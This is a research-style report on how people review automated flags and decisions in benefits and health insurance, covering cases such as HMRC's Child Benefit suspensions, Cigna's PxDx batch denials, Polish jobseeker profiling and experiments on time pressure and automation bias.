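DWP received extra money for 2025–26, and Sayce told MPs in the Work and Pensions Committee's *Carers benefits beyond the Sayce Review* (2026) that the department had cleared the backlog and committed to looking at every alert. She could see why checking only half the alerts made sense for recovering money, but called that "such a narrow perspective".

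The all-or-nothing rule will last until 2030–31. Lanyon (2026), in *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026*, reports that carers will then lose £1 of allowance for each £1 they earn above the limit. Under the new rule, the carer who earned £2 a week too much would owe £104 after a year. Until then, a carer who earns a penny over the current £204 limit every week loses £4,495.40 a year.

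### The employment check that HMRC dropped

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, and claimants generally have to live in the UK. To find people who had moved abroad, HMRC had the Home Office match claimants against airline passenger records and flag those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) is the fullest account of what followed.

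HMRC knew the travel data could not establish where someone lived. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip could look like a real one. During a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and tax, for evidence of continuing UK employment. If they found it, HMRC dropped the flag and kept paying the benefit. Otherwise, it suspended the benefit immediately and asked the family to prove that they lived in the UK.

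At a workshop in May 2025, staff preparing to expand the scheme moved the PAYE check to the end of the process. HMRC told the auditors that staffing was the main reason. It had planned to use people with compliance experience from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. HMRC considered the check too complicated for them because it required judgement about such things as gaps in pay and international employers. Ministers explained it differently in a parliamentary answer, saying that HMRC had left out the check "in order to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025).

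The two explanations are compatible, but the auditors' is more informative. The same parliamentary answer mentions funding for 180 extra counter-fraud staff, so HMRC had money to recruit. It lacked people with the right experience when the work began.

HMRC said that staff made every suspension manually, so the process was not fully automated. But staff involvement did little to protect families, because staff stopped the money before checking employment records. By October 2025 they had done this in 23,794 cases. The commonly quoted figure of about 23,500 comes from an earlier count of 23,489, reported in The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

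### How many families were eligible

By April 2026 HMRC had settled nearly all the cases.

| Outcome | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, 14,156 families, or 59 percent, turned out to be eligible or passed the PAYE check. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* gives 71 percent at the end of December, when HMRC had settled most of the eligible cases but few of the others.

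The final figure could be too high or too low. HMRC eventually allowed families to confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which may have let some ineligible claimants through. It also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible.

Dropping the PAYE check explains only part of the harm. The simplified version that HMRC later introduced cleared 5,327 families, 38 percent of those who turned out to be eligible or passed the check. The other 8,829 would probably have lost their payments even if HMRC had run that check first. Even in the pilot, where experienced staff ran the full check, 39 percent of the families whose payments they then suspended were eligible.

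Much of the remaining harm came from the data. The first rollout used only flight records, so people could seem never to have returned if they flew out and came home by ferry, or if they lived in Northern Ireland, flew from Belfast and came back through Dublin. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout began. Some of the absences found were from before the child was born. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

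Bad data stopped payments because HMRC's policy was to suspend them before making enquiries. HMRC then made eligibility harder to prove by sending travellers to most European countries a 14-page form with more than 70 questions.

### What HMRC restored

HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler PAYE check, which shows that they could have done some version of the check earlier with training. HMRC apologised and gave families four more weeks to send evidence. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. By the end of December it had completed 93 percent of the enquiries into eligible families, but it could not give the auditors an average time for restoring payments.

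When the scheme resumed in March 2026, the PAYE check again came first. Families now had a month to reply before HMRC suspended payments, and the travel data included ferries and trains. HMRC excluded children born after the absence and Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. It also limited new enquiries to 50 a week at first, compared with 5,240 in the busiest week of 2025, and had a separate team review how each case was handled. Restoring the check reversed the staffing decision, and the month's notice and better travel data should help eligible families whom the check would have missed.

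### A growing debt and a stopped payment

At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week in Child Benefit, so an eight-week suspension would leave them £359.60 short until HMRC repaid it. The carer whose alert stayed unread for a year would keep her weekly money but end up owing almost twelve times the family's shortfall. She may spend years repaying it, but the family has to manage without the money immediately, while gathering papers to prove that they never left.

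The stopped payments were also much easier to notice than the unread alerts. Families began calling HMRC, which changed its process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. Carers did not know about the alerts, so they could not complain, and DWP continued to investigate only about half the cases from 2020–21 to 2023–24.

DWP has tested warning carers by text before an investigator is free. From July to September 2024, it sent more than 3,500 texts telling carers that they had exceeded the earnings limit. Nearly 2,000 replied, and DWP identified about 2,500 overpayments. The texts could stop a debt from growing, but the faulty averaging guidance was still in force, so some recipients may have been within the legal limit.

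## Review times from computer logs: evidence from health insurers

The hours per case for Dutch and Australian reviewers are inferred from staffing figures and a disputed target. Case-handling software can provide more direct evidence by recording when someone opens a file or approves a decision. The best-known figure of this kind is for a private company, the American health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 denials. That figure comes from Cigna's internal documents, but it may not be a measured time.

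### What a log measures

Suppose a benefits officer approves one flag at 9:40, answers email until 10:00, and then opens another flagged claim. She reads it for five minutes, telephones the employer for twelve, and types a note for three. She leaves the file open during a 25-minute meeting and approves the flag when she returns at 10:45. Her handling time for this claim is 20 minutes, but a log could show 45 minutes if it counts from when she opened the claim, or 65 if it counts from her previous approval.

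| What the software records | Result for this claim | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Time the file was open | 45 minutes | Includes the meeting |
| Time with keyboard or mouse activity | 8 minutes | Leaves out the phone call |
| Time since the previous approval | 65 minutes | Includes the email and the meeting |
| Time per flag if she approves this one in a batch of 20, in 10 seconds | Half a second | Leaves out all the work before the approval |

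The first three measures can also understate the time spent on review. An officer who reads a printout may open the file on screen for only a moment. An officer who spends an hour working on three claims together may then approve all three within a minute.

A record of which documents the officer opened can be more useful than any of these times. If the employer's payroll exists only in the software and she never opened it, she did not check the wages against it.

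### How Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches

In March 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum published a joint investigation of a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna covers some tests and treatments only for certain diagnoses. When a doctor's bill arrives, software compares the procedure with the diagnosis, and Cigna pays automatically if they match. If they do not, the software passes the claim to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to deny it as not medically necessary.

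Former employees said the medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

Cigna had previously paid many of these claims without looking at them, because an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Cigna was paying for every such test without review at the time, and estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that having doctors review each denial manually would require hiring many more doctors.

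Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica. That comes to about 100 hours of review, or two and a half working weeks for one person. Three doctors made about 264,000 denials over two months early that year, including 121,000 by Cheryl Dopke.

Dopke's count of denials is stronger evidence than the 1.2-second average because it puts an upper limit on her review time, however the average was calculated. If she had spent 160 hours a month on denials alone, she would have had less than 10 seconds for each. This limit does depend on the count, which comes from an internal spreadsheet. Former Cigna doctors said the column headed "PxDx" showed total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. For comparison, ProPublica cites court testimony in a case involving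 another insurer, Aetna, that one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year.

### Where the 1.2 seconds came from

ProPublica's first article attributes the average to Cigna's documents. A follow-up is slightly more specific, citing "internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast they worked". Neither article explains whether Cigna or the reporters calculated the average, or whether anyone had timed the doctors.

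Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, examined Cigna's "productivity dashboards" for January and February 2022. These spreadsheets listed how many cases each medical director had handled and gave a "handle time" for each type of task. The handle time for a prior authorization, a request to approve treatment in advance, was four minutes. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took to issue a decision, but Debby Day, a former medical director, and others said it was the most time they were supposed to spend.

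The dashboards gave handle times in minutes, and 1.2 seconds is exactly 0.02 minutes. The figure could therefore be the handle time that Cigna assigned to a PxDx denial rather than a direct measurement, though the articles do not confirm this. If so, it might be a rounded average or an allowance, depending on whose account of handle times is correct. If it was rounded to 0.02 minutes, the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5 seconds, which would put the total between 75 and 125 hours.

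The dashboards also gave each doctor a score. Rucker and Armstrong multiplied each doctor's cases by their handle times and divided by the hours the doctor worked. The results matched the scores of 87 percent of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others. Cigna said that the formula might be inaccurate and that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but did not explain how.

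Such a score cannot show how long a doctor spent on a case. For example, a doctor who works 150 hours in a month and decides 1,575 prior authorizations, counted at four minutes each, is credited with 105 hours and scores 70 percent. She would get the same score whether she spent four minutes on each case and 45 hours in meetings and training, or all 150 hours on reviews at nearly six minutes each. Cigna said the score compared time spent on medical judgment with time spent on other work, which fits the first case, while the reporters took it as a measure of pace, which fits the second.

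In October 2020 Cigna placed Day on an improvement plan that required her to raise this score to at least 70 percent or risk dismissal. Day reviewed cases that nurses had recommended denying or were unsure about, not PxDx claims. She said she was slow because she checked the files, where she found mistakes such as a mother listed as the patient instead of her newborn baby. She also said that nobody would tell her how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions when she asked. Cigna called her a disgruntled former employee and said that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, but that managers might discuss the figure with an unusually slow doctor.

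Day and Cigna also disagreed about which decision took less time. Day said doctors kept up by denying, because they could paste in wording the nurse had prepared. Another former medical director agreed. Cigna replied that approving everything would be far quicker, since a denial requires a deeper review and a letter. Both could be right if a denial took longer when done in full, but doctors under pressure skipped most of the procedure.

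The four-minute handle time also gives a sense of what Muney's extra hiring would have involved. At four minutes each, 300,000 denials would take 20,000 hours to review. To finish in two months, Cigna would have needed about 86 full-time doctors, assuming 1,400 productive hours a year each, compared with the little over 70 doctors who were sent its dashboard.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the first article "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It also said that most patients paid nothing extra after a denial, because doctors in its network should not bill them for it.

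On an undated page about the process, Cigna says it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through PxDx. If the other 6 percent were the 300,000 denials, about 5 million claims went through PxDx in those two months. The 94 percent figure is relevant to Cigna's claim that PxDx speeds up payment, but not to how carefully doctors examined the remaining claims.

After the first article, Cigna gave ProPublica four examples of what it considered errors or omissions, none of which concerned the 1.2-second figure. Two years later, its lawyers wrote in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), that evidence would show the figure to be inaccurate, but they did not offer another. They said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial.

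This defence has merit. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor who knows the policy can quickly see that the diagnosis code on a bill is not on the list. But a quick check of the codes would find only errors in matching codes to the list. It could not show that a patient needed the test for a reason the bill did not mention.

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, had such a claim. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Dopke signed the PxDx denial. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified. The second Cigna doctor reached the wrong result even with the records, so more time at the first review might not have prevented the denial.

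### The lawsuit in 2026

Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the members' claim for unpaid benefits but let part of the case continue. Cigna had argued that its doctors' control of PxDx satisfied the plan's requirement that a medical director decide medical necessity (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Drozd held that this requirement did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Because he was ruling on Cigna's motion to dismiss, which tests whether the members' allegations would amount to a valid claim if true, he made no finding about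 how long the doctors spent reviewing claims.

The case was still at the evidence stage in August 2026. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned eight Cigna witnesses or representatives. They were to question the last company representative in mid-October. The two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of members. An existing order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The parties are sharing witnesses with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. Cigna*. Either case could reveal how Cigna arrived at its handle times.

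### A target for agreeing with the software

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faced a different accusation. Its subsidiary naviHealth used software called nH Predict to estimate how many days patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal health programme for older people, would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT investigated the software using internal sources, confidential company documents and court records, according to the Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*.

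In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the predicted number of days, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In 2023 it narrowed the target to 1 percent. STAT calls this an overall target in its entry for the Online Journalism Awards and describes employees who faced dismissal if they did not keep to the predictions.

This target required agreement with the predictions, not speed. Suppose a case manager has 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, and the target applies to their total of 1,000 days. If one patient needs 15 extra days, a 3 percent margin would cover them, since it allows 30. A 1 percent margin allows only 10, so the manager would miss the target unless other patients left early. Another hour to study the case would not help her meet the target, and it might make that harder if she found more patients who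 needed to stay longer.

UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. That is hard to reconcile with a 1 percent margin, particularly if employees could lose their jobs for missing it.

Patients' families and estates have sued, and their lawyers claim that over 90 percent of appealed denials based on nH Predict are reversed, though few patients appeal. According to a summary by the insurance broker NFP, a later US Senate committee report on the wider industry found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of care after a hospital stay. That finding supports the concern about the software, but it does not separate the effect of the staff targets from that of the predictions.

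### What carries over to public agencies

None of the evidence discussed so far from Dutch, Australian, American or British benefit agencies includes a log of how long an officer took to review a flag. Michigan's case files come closest, but the software made the decisions that took several seconds. Some welfare officers in these schemes may have reviewed cases in seconds, but no measurement supports the claim that they did.

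Agencies may already have the records needed to estimate review times. For example, an auditor could use the times of username entries in Michigan's MiDAS system to calculate the gaps between one examiner's decisions, and check for batch approvals before interpreting those gaps. Even a simple count of decisions can set an upper limit on the average review time, as it does for Dopke. An officer who signed 40,000 decisions in a 140-hour month would have had an average of at most 12.6 seconds for each, however the software recorded the approvals.

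Cigna's example is most relevant to agencies whose software allows batch approval. Even where a rule requires a person to decide, staff at these agencies could also sign thousands of decisions with very little review. The financial reasoning could apply too, because a public agency may find that checking a small debt costs more than the debt is worth.

The 1.2-second figure itself does not apply to public agencies. A PxDx denial depended on codes already on the bill, and usually concerned a few hundred dollars for treatment the patient had received. A benefits officer may have to work out what someone earned over many months, using evidence that is not in the file. Dutch reviewers also had to write up each case, which takes longer than a second.

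UnitedHealth's target has no clear counterpart in the benefit schemes, which based their targets on finished cases, debts or money. A manager who wanted to know whether officers were free to disagree with the software would have to look at what happened to officers who often disagreed with it.

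## What caseworkers say in surveys and interviews

Computer logs can show how long reviewers took, but not why they accepted what the software produced. Researchers have asked or watched staff to find out, mostly in related work such as sorting jobseekers or screening reports of child abuse. Robodebt officers said that pressure had led them to cut corners. In the studies from Poland and the United States, staff were often short of time, but it was mainly the researchers who said this explained how staff used the software.

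### How Polish job centres profiled jobseekers

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third were given the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they could not appeal. Staff could accept or change the software's profile, much as a reviewer can accept or overrule an automated flag.

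Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe how the process worked:

1. The software answered eight of 24 questions from existing records, such as the person's age, education and length of unemployment.
2. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and matched each reply to a fixed list of answers. The ministry advised counsellors not to show jobseekers the list.
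3. The software scored the answers and assigned a profile.
4. The counsellor could change the profile, but had to type a justification. An on-screen warning pointed out that the system recorded every change.

Counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, or about one in 172, although 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed at least one. These figures are compatible because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and at that rate would have changed one or two of their profiles.

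The ministry's electronic system recorded an average interview length of 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less. These measured times cover the interview but not the time the counsellor spent considering the result. They may also exclude any discussion before the counsellor opened the questionnaire.

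### Whether counsellors blamed lack of time

According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, one reason for the few changes was that the written justification took time and the ministry might check it, but they do not quote a counsellor who said so. They are also cautious about the interviews, writing that counsellors' choices "may be related to the caseload". The counsellors they quote complain about unclear questions and answer lists that did not fit people's lives.

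The explanation is plausible, because if a justification took five minutes, changing a profile would nearly double the time spent on a typical case. But a counsellor who feared a ministry check might have left the profile unchanged even with time to spare. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category.

Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation that campaigned against the profiling system, based its report on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. The report estimated about seven minutes per interview at one office that said it was short of staff. In interviews for the OECD, labour office staff said they were having to do more administrative work, including detailed reporting and new assessments of clients. They were describing their jobs in general, not their reasons for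 accepting a profile.

### What an override rate of 0.58 percent can mean

Counsellors can have the same override rate whether they correct most of the software's mistakes or few of them. Suppose the software assigns 10,000 profiles and counsellors change 58. They may have corrected nearly all the mistakes if 60 profiles were wrong, but fewer than 6 percent if 1,000 were.

GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44 percent of job centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. This gives some reason to doubt that counsellors accepted its profiles because the profiles were good. But the staff did not necessarily think the profiles were wrong. Job centres had little to offer people with the third profile, so even an accurate result might not have helped a counsellor decide what to do next.

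Counsellors could also influence a profile without overriding it. The answer list had no option for homelessness, so one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if she thought a missing address was the main obstacle to work. GISWatch reports that some staff adjusted profiles to suit what the jobseeker wanted, while many others accepted the computer's result. The override figures don't count answers chosen to produce a particular profile, so the 0.58 percent understates how much staff shaped the results, though some of this influence came from quick guesses about a person's circumstances.

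A change in the override rate can be more informative than its level. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, recommend that senior staff investigate if overrides suddenly drop. Lack of time is a likely cause if the drop follows a large increase in caseloads, but after a software update, the drop may mean that the software has improved.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, published Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's *Rethinking the Loop* with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub as guidance for US benefit agencies. *Rethinking the Loop* recommends that agencies increase staff time as caseloads and automated decisions grow, avoid rewarding speed, and consider presuming that an applicant qualifies if human review delays the decision. It also points out that caseworkers are often best placed to notice problems but have little authority over how the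 agency uses the software.

The guidance drew on existing research and a workshop with advocates, officials, technical and legal experts, and benefit recipients. It was not a survey of caseworkers, so it cannot show how many lack time for review. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge there is little research on what human oversight should look like in practice.

### Timed breaks at Centrelink

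More recent complaints about time pressure come from call centre staff at Services Australia (formerly DHS). For *Centrelink staff claim toilet breaks are being timed by management in crackdown* (2024), Basford Canales spoke to workers who withheld their names for fear of losing their jobs. They had to enter a code whenever they stopped taking calls, and a team leader could see the codes in real time. If they overran a five-minute break, the system counted the extra time as "customer lost time".

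Workers said as little as 30 minutes of lost time in a month, about 90 seconds per working day, could lead to a warning and performance management. Two of them described pressure to resolve queries quickly and send callers to online services. The Community and Public Service Union was concerned about reports that managers were circulating leaderboards of the "worst" performers.

Services Australia replied that it was committed to a safe and healthy workplace, and that its call centres worked to a schedule so that customers got timely service. Its quoted reply did not address the 30-minute figure. The agency had a serious backlog of calls, and the average wait rose from 18 minutes in July and August 2022 to 32 minutes a year later. The government had hired 3,000 more staff, mostly for call centres, and the last were in training by January 2024.

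These accounts describe how closely the agency timed staff who answered telephones. They make it more believable that its managers also watched output closely elsewhere, but they do not show how long anyone had to review a flag.

### Who answers, and how they explain themselves

A few anonymous workers may not be typical of a large agency. Basford Canales reports Australian Public Service census results that include nearly 27,000 responses from Services Australia staff. Only 53 percent believed the agency cared about their health and wellbeing, and 33 percent wanted to leave their role within a year. The agency came 96th out of 100. This suggests dissatisfaction was widespread, but the reported answers don't cover caseloads or processing targets.

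The answers were also a poor predictor of how many people would leave. A third of the respondents is about 8,900 people, but Services Australia was losing 140 to 180 workers a month, or roughly 1,700 to 2,200 a year. Part of the gap may come from people who wanted another job within the agency. The agency's deputy chief executive called the losses "broadly comparable" to those across the Australian job market.

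Unions can survey caseworkers about targets directly, but those who reply may differ from those who do not. Suppose 300 of an office's 1,000 workers feel too rushed to review cases properly. If 30 percent of them answer the survey and only 10 percent of the others do, the union gets 90 replies from rushed workers and 70 from the rest. It would then report that 56 percent feel rushed, when the true figure is 30 percent. The survey could also understate the figure if the busiest workers had no time to fill it in.

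Even a representative survey depends on how staff explain their own conduct. A reviewer who approved a wrong flag may prefer to blame her workload, since that makes her manager responsible. She may also sincerely believe this and be wrong, because automation bias is hard to notice in oneself. Another reviewer might not mention a target for fear of being punished for complaining. Questions about specific events are more useful, such as how many cases a reviewer closed yesterday or what happened the last time she rejected a flag.

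### Repairing an algorithm's errors

Researchers who watch people work depend less on these explanations. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of fieldwork at an American child welfare agency. Caseworkers there collected information about families and entered it into algorithms that informed important decisions. When the algorithms disrupted those decisions or the agency's paperwork, caseworkers did extra work to fix the problems, despite organisational pressure and limited time and resources.

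Like the workers in the coping research who bent rules in clients' favour, these caseworkers did not simply give in to overload. But the software's errors added to their work, so an agency that expects software to save time could end up with less time for each case, even if it keeps the same staff.

One simple tool led to better outcomes. It supported caseworkers' own decisions, using an approach that took account of families' trauma. The agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

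### When call screeners rejected wrong scores

The best evidence of staff correcting software comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child scored 18 or more for risk of removal from home, the software marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to override the mark.

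A fault caused the software to display some wrong scores, often because it had read parts of a family's record as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. When the software marked an investigation as mandatory, screeners sent the case for investigation 66 percent of the time. The figure was 57 percent when the recalculated score did not justify the mark.

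Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later repeated the analysis with stricter methods in a second paper, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It covered 10,946 reports received after the tool was introduced. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent of them and too high in 24 percent, though often only slightly.

Screeners were good at catching displayed scores that were too low. They investigated these cases more often than cases with the same recalculated score where the displayed score was correct. The investigations were more likely to lead to services for the family or a reopened case, which suggests that the screeners had noticed real risks.

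In benefits, the more relevant error is flagging someone who should not be flagged, and the evidence on that is much weaker. Only 41 reports in the second analysis were wrongly marked mandatory. Screeners seemed more likely to investigate these than similar unmarked reports, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues treat this as a hint of automation bias, but there were too few cases to be sure. If the 57 percent in the first paper came from a similar number of cases, the nine-point difference is only about four reports.

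The two results may still both be right, because a wrong mark could persuade screeners less often than a correct one but more often than no mark.

The conditions in Allegheny differed from those in Poland in several ways:

| | Polish job counsellors | Allegheny call screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5.2 minutes per interview on average | Not measured |
| Information | Existing records and the jobseeker's answers | The call and the county's records on the family |
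| Authority | Could change any profile, with a written justification | Needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory mark |
| Output rejected | 0.58% of all profiles | 34% of mandatory marks |

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that having time to inspect the records may have helped the screeners, but they could not test this using past decisions. *Sibyl* (2021) offers a rough comparison. Its researchers watched a team in a Colorado county screen reports without an algorithm. The team spent five to ten minutes on each case, including one or two minutes of discussion before the decision. A few minutes can therefore be enough to reach a decision if the information is ready, but the researchers did not measure how many decisions were right.

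Allegheny's screeners could open the county's records and see the correct family history even when the software had misread it, and many had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* summarises research in which screeners had little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. That distrust may have encouraged them to check the records.

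The county's limited capacity may also have made it easier to reject a flag. The county investigated about as many cases as its resources allowed, so each rejection left room for another investigation. In contrast, a Dutch reviewer whose office had to bring in €25 million a year had an incentive to accept flags.

A newer study, *Better Together* (2025), supports the view that information only staff have is important. In this randomised field experiment in child protection, social workers knew what the algorithm took into account and what only they could see. Their oversight reduced the scrutiny Hispanic children would have faced from the algorithm. The algorithm made workers less inclined to investigate Black children, particularly those with low risk scores.

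Polish counsellors also heard things their software had no place for, such as a criminal record, yet they rarely changed a profile. They had less time than the Colorado team often had, but they also made a different kind of decision under different rules, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to time.

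## Experiments on time pressure and automated advice

Polish counsellors and Allegheny call screeners worked under such different conditions that nobody can tell how much time pressure mattered. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning time limits at random. Participants judge a series of cases using software advice that the researchers have made wrong in some cases. Either some participants get less time than others, or each participant gets less time for some of the cases. Because the time limits are random, a clear difference in how often people accept the wrong advice is probably due to time.

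In most of these experiments, people who had to hurry relied more on the software. The effect on how often they followed wrong advice varied more, from a large increase to no detectable increase. Most of the participants were online volunteers who spent seconds or minutes on each case, not caseworkers with a queue of flags.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Suppose two teams of reviewers, one with enough time and one in a hurry, each receive 1,000 flags, 50 of which are wrong.

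| | Enough time | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags accepted | 910 of 950 | 950 of 950 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 40 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Share of wrong flags accepted | 20% | 96% |

The hurried team is slightly more accurate, but it approves debts against 48 people who owe nothing, compared with 10 for the careful team. The careful team's extra mistakes cost public money because it does not pursue 40 real overpayments. An agency that looked only at accuracy would see no reason to give the hurried team more time.

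The same arithmetic helps explain why some researchers have found that time pressure improves results. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports that Rice and Keller (2009) found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did at least as well as the aid. That is a good result if the aid is nearly always right and its few mistakes do little harm, but a benefits office has reviewers specifically to catch those mistakes.

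### How much more wrong advice people accept

Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. After 15 practice cases, each person judged 36 more with the software's prediction on screen, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. The researchers reversed the software's correct prediction in eight cases that people had a fair chance of judging correctly. Participants accepted 52 percent of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 33 percent when they had 25.

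Acceptance fell by about 1 percentage point for each extra second. This estimate is rough, because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, and the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8 points. The researchers had also told participants that the software was 85 percent accurate, but only 58 percent of the predictions they then saw were right.

Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving more of a fixed amount of review time to the cases where the software is least sure. This works best if the software's confidence matches its accuracy and people are better than the software at the doubtful cases. Robodebt would have failed the first condition, because its averaging produced an exact debt whether or not the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

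In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave people logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. The software recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, a correct but second-best one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with timers and a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle.

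Among people who saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, those under time pressure accepted 59 percent of the bad recommendations, compared with 41 percent for those without a timer. They averaged 41 seconds instead of 76. Their accuracy was only slightly lower, at 74 percent instead of 77, so a manager checking only accuracy would have missed most of the change. The 59 percent includes second-best medicines, which are a milder mistake than wrong ones.

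People accepted two in five bad recommendations even with no timer, and they accepted more under time pressure. The untimed result supports Green's argument that people are poor at catching an algorithm's errors whether or not they are rushed.

A similar result comes from Tatasciore and Loft (2024), whose participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. According to Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, participants caught fewer of the software's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

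### Whether people see the advice first

Swaroop and colleagues also tested people who had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation, and people who got a random mix of early advice, late advice and no advice.

| Experiment | When the advice appeared | Bad advice accepted with more time | Bad advice accepted with less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues (25 or 10 seconds) | With the case | 33% | 52% |
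| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment (no timer or 60 seconds) | With the puzzle | 51% | 56% |
| | After the person's own answer | 37% | 42% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment (no timer or 60 seconds) | With the puzzle | 41% | 59% |
| | After the person's own answer | 36% | 44% |
| | Random mix | 50% | 44% |

In the first experiment, with 159 people, acceptance of bad advice rose from 51 to 56 percent under time pressure, a difference that could easily have been chance. In the second experiment, it rose clearly when the advice came with the puzzle. With the random mix, it was lower under time pressure, but the difference was small compared with the uncertainty in the figures.

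Under time pressure, people spent 55 seconds per puzzle when they had to answer before seeing the advice and 41 seconds when they did not. The extra time was most useful to people who tended to accept bad advice. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group, their accuracy on hard puzzles was 70 percent when they answered first and 55 percent when the advice came first.

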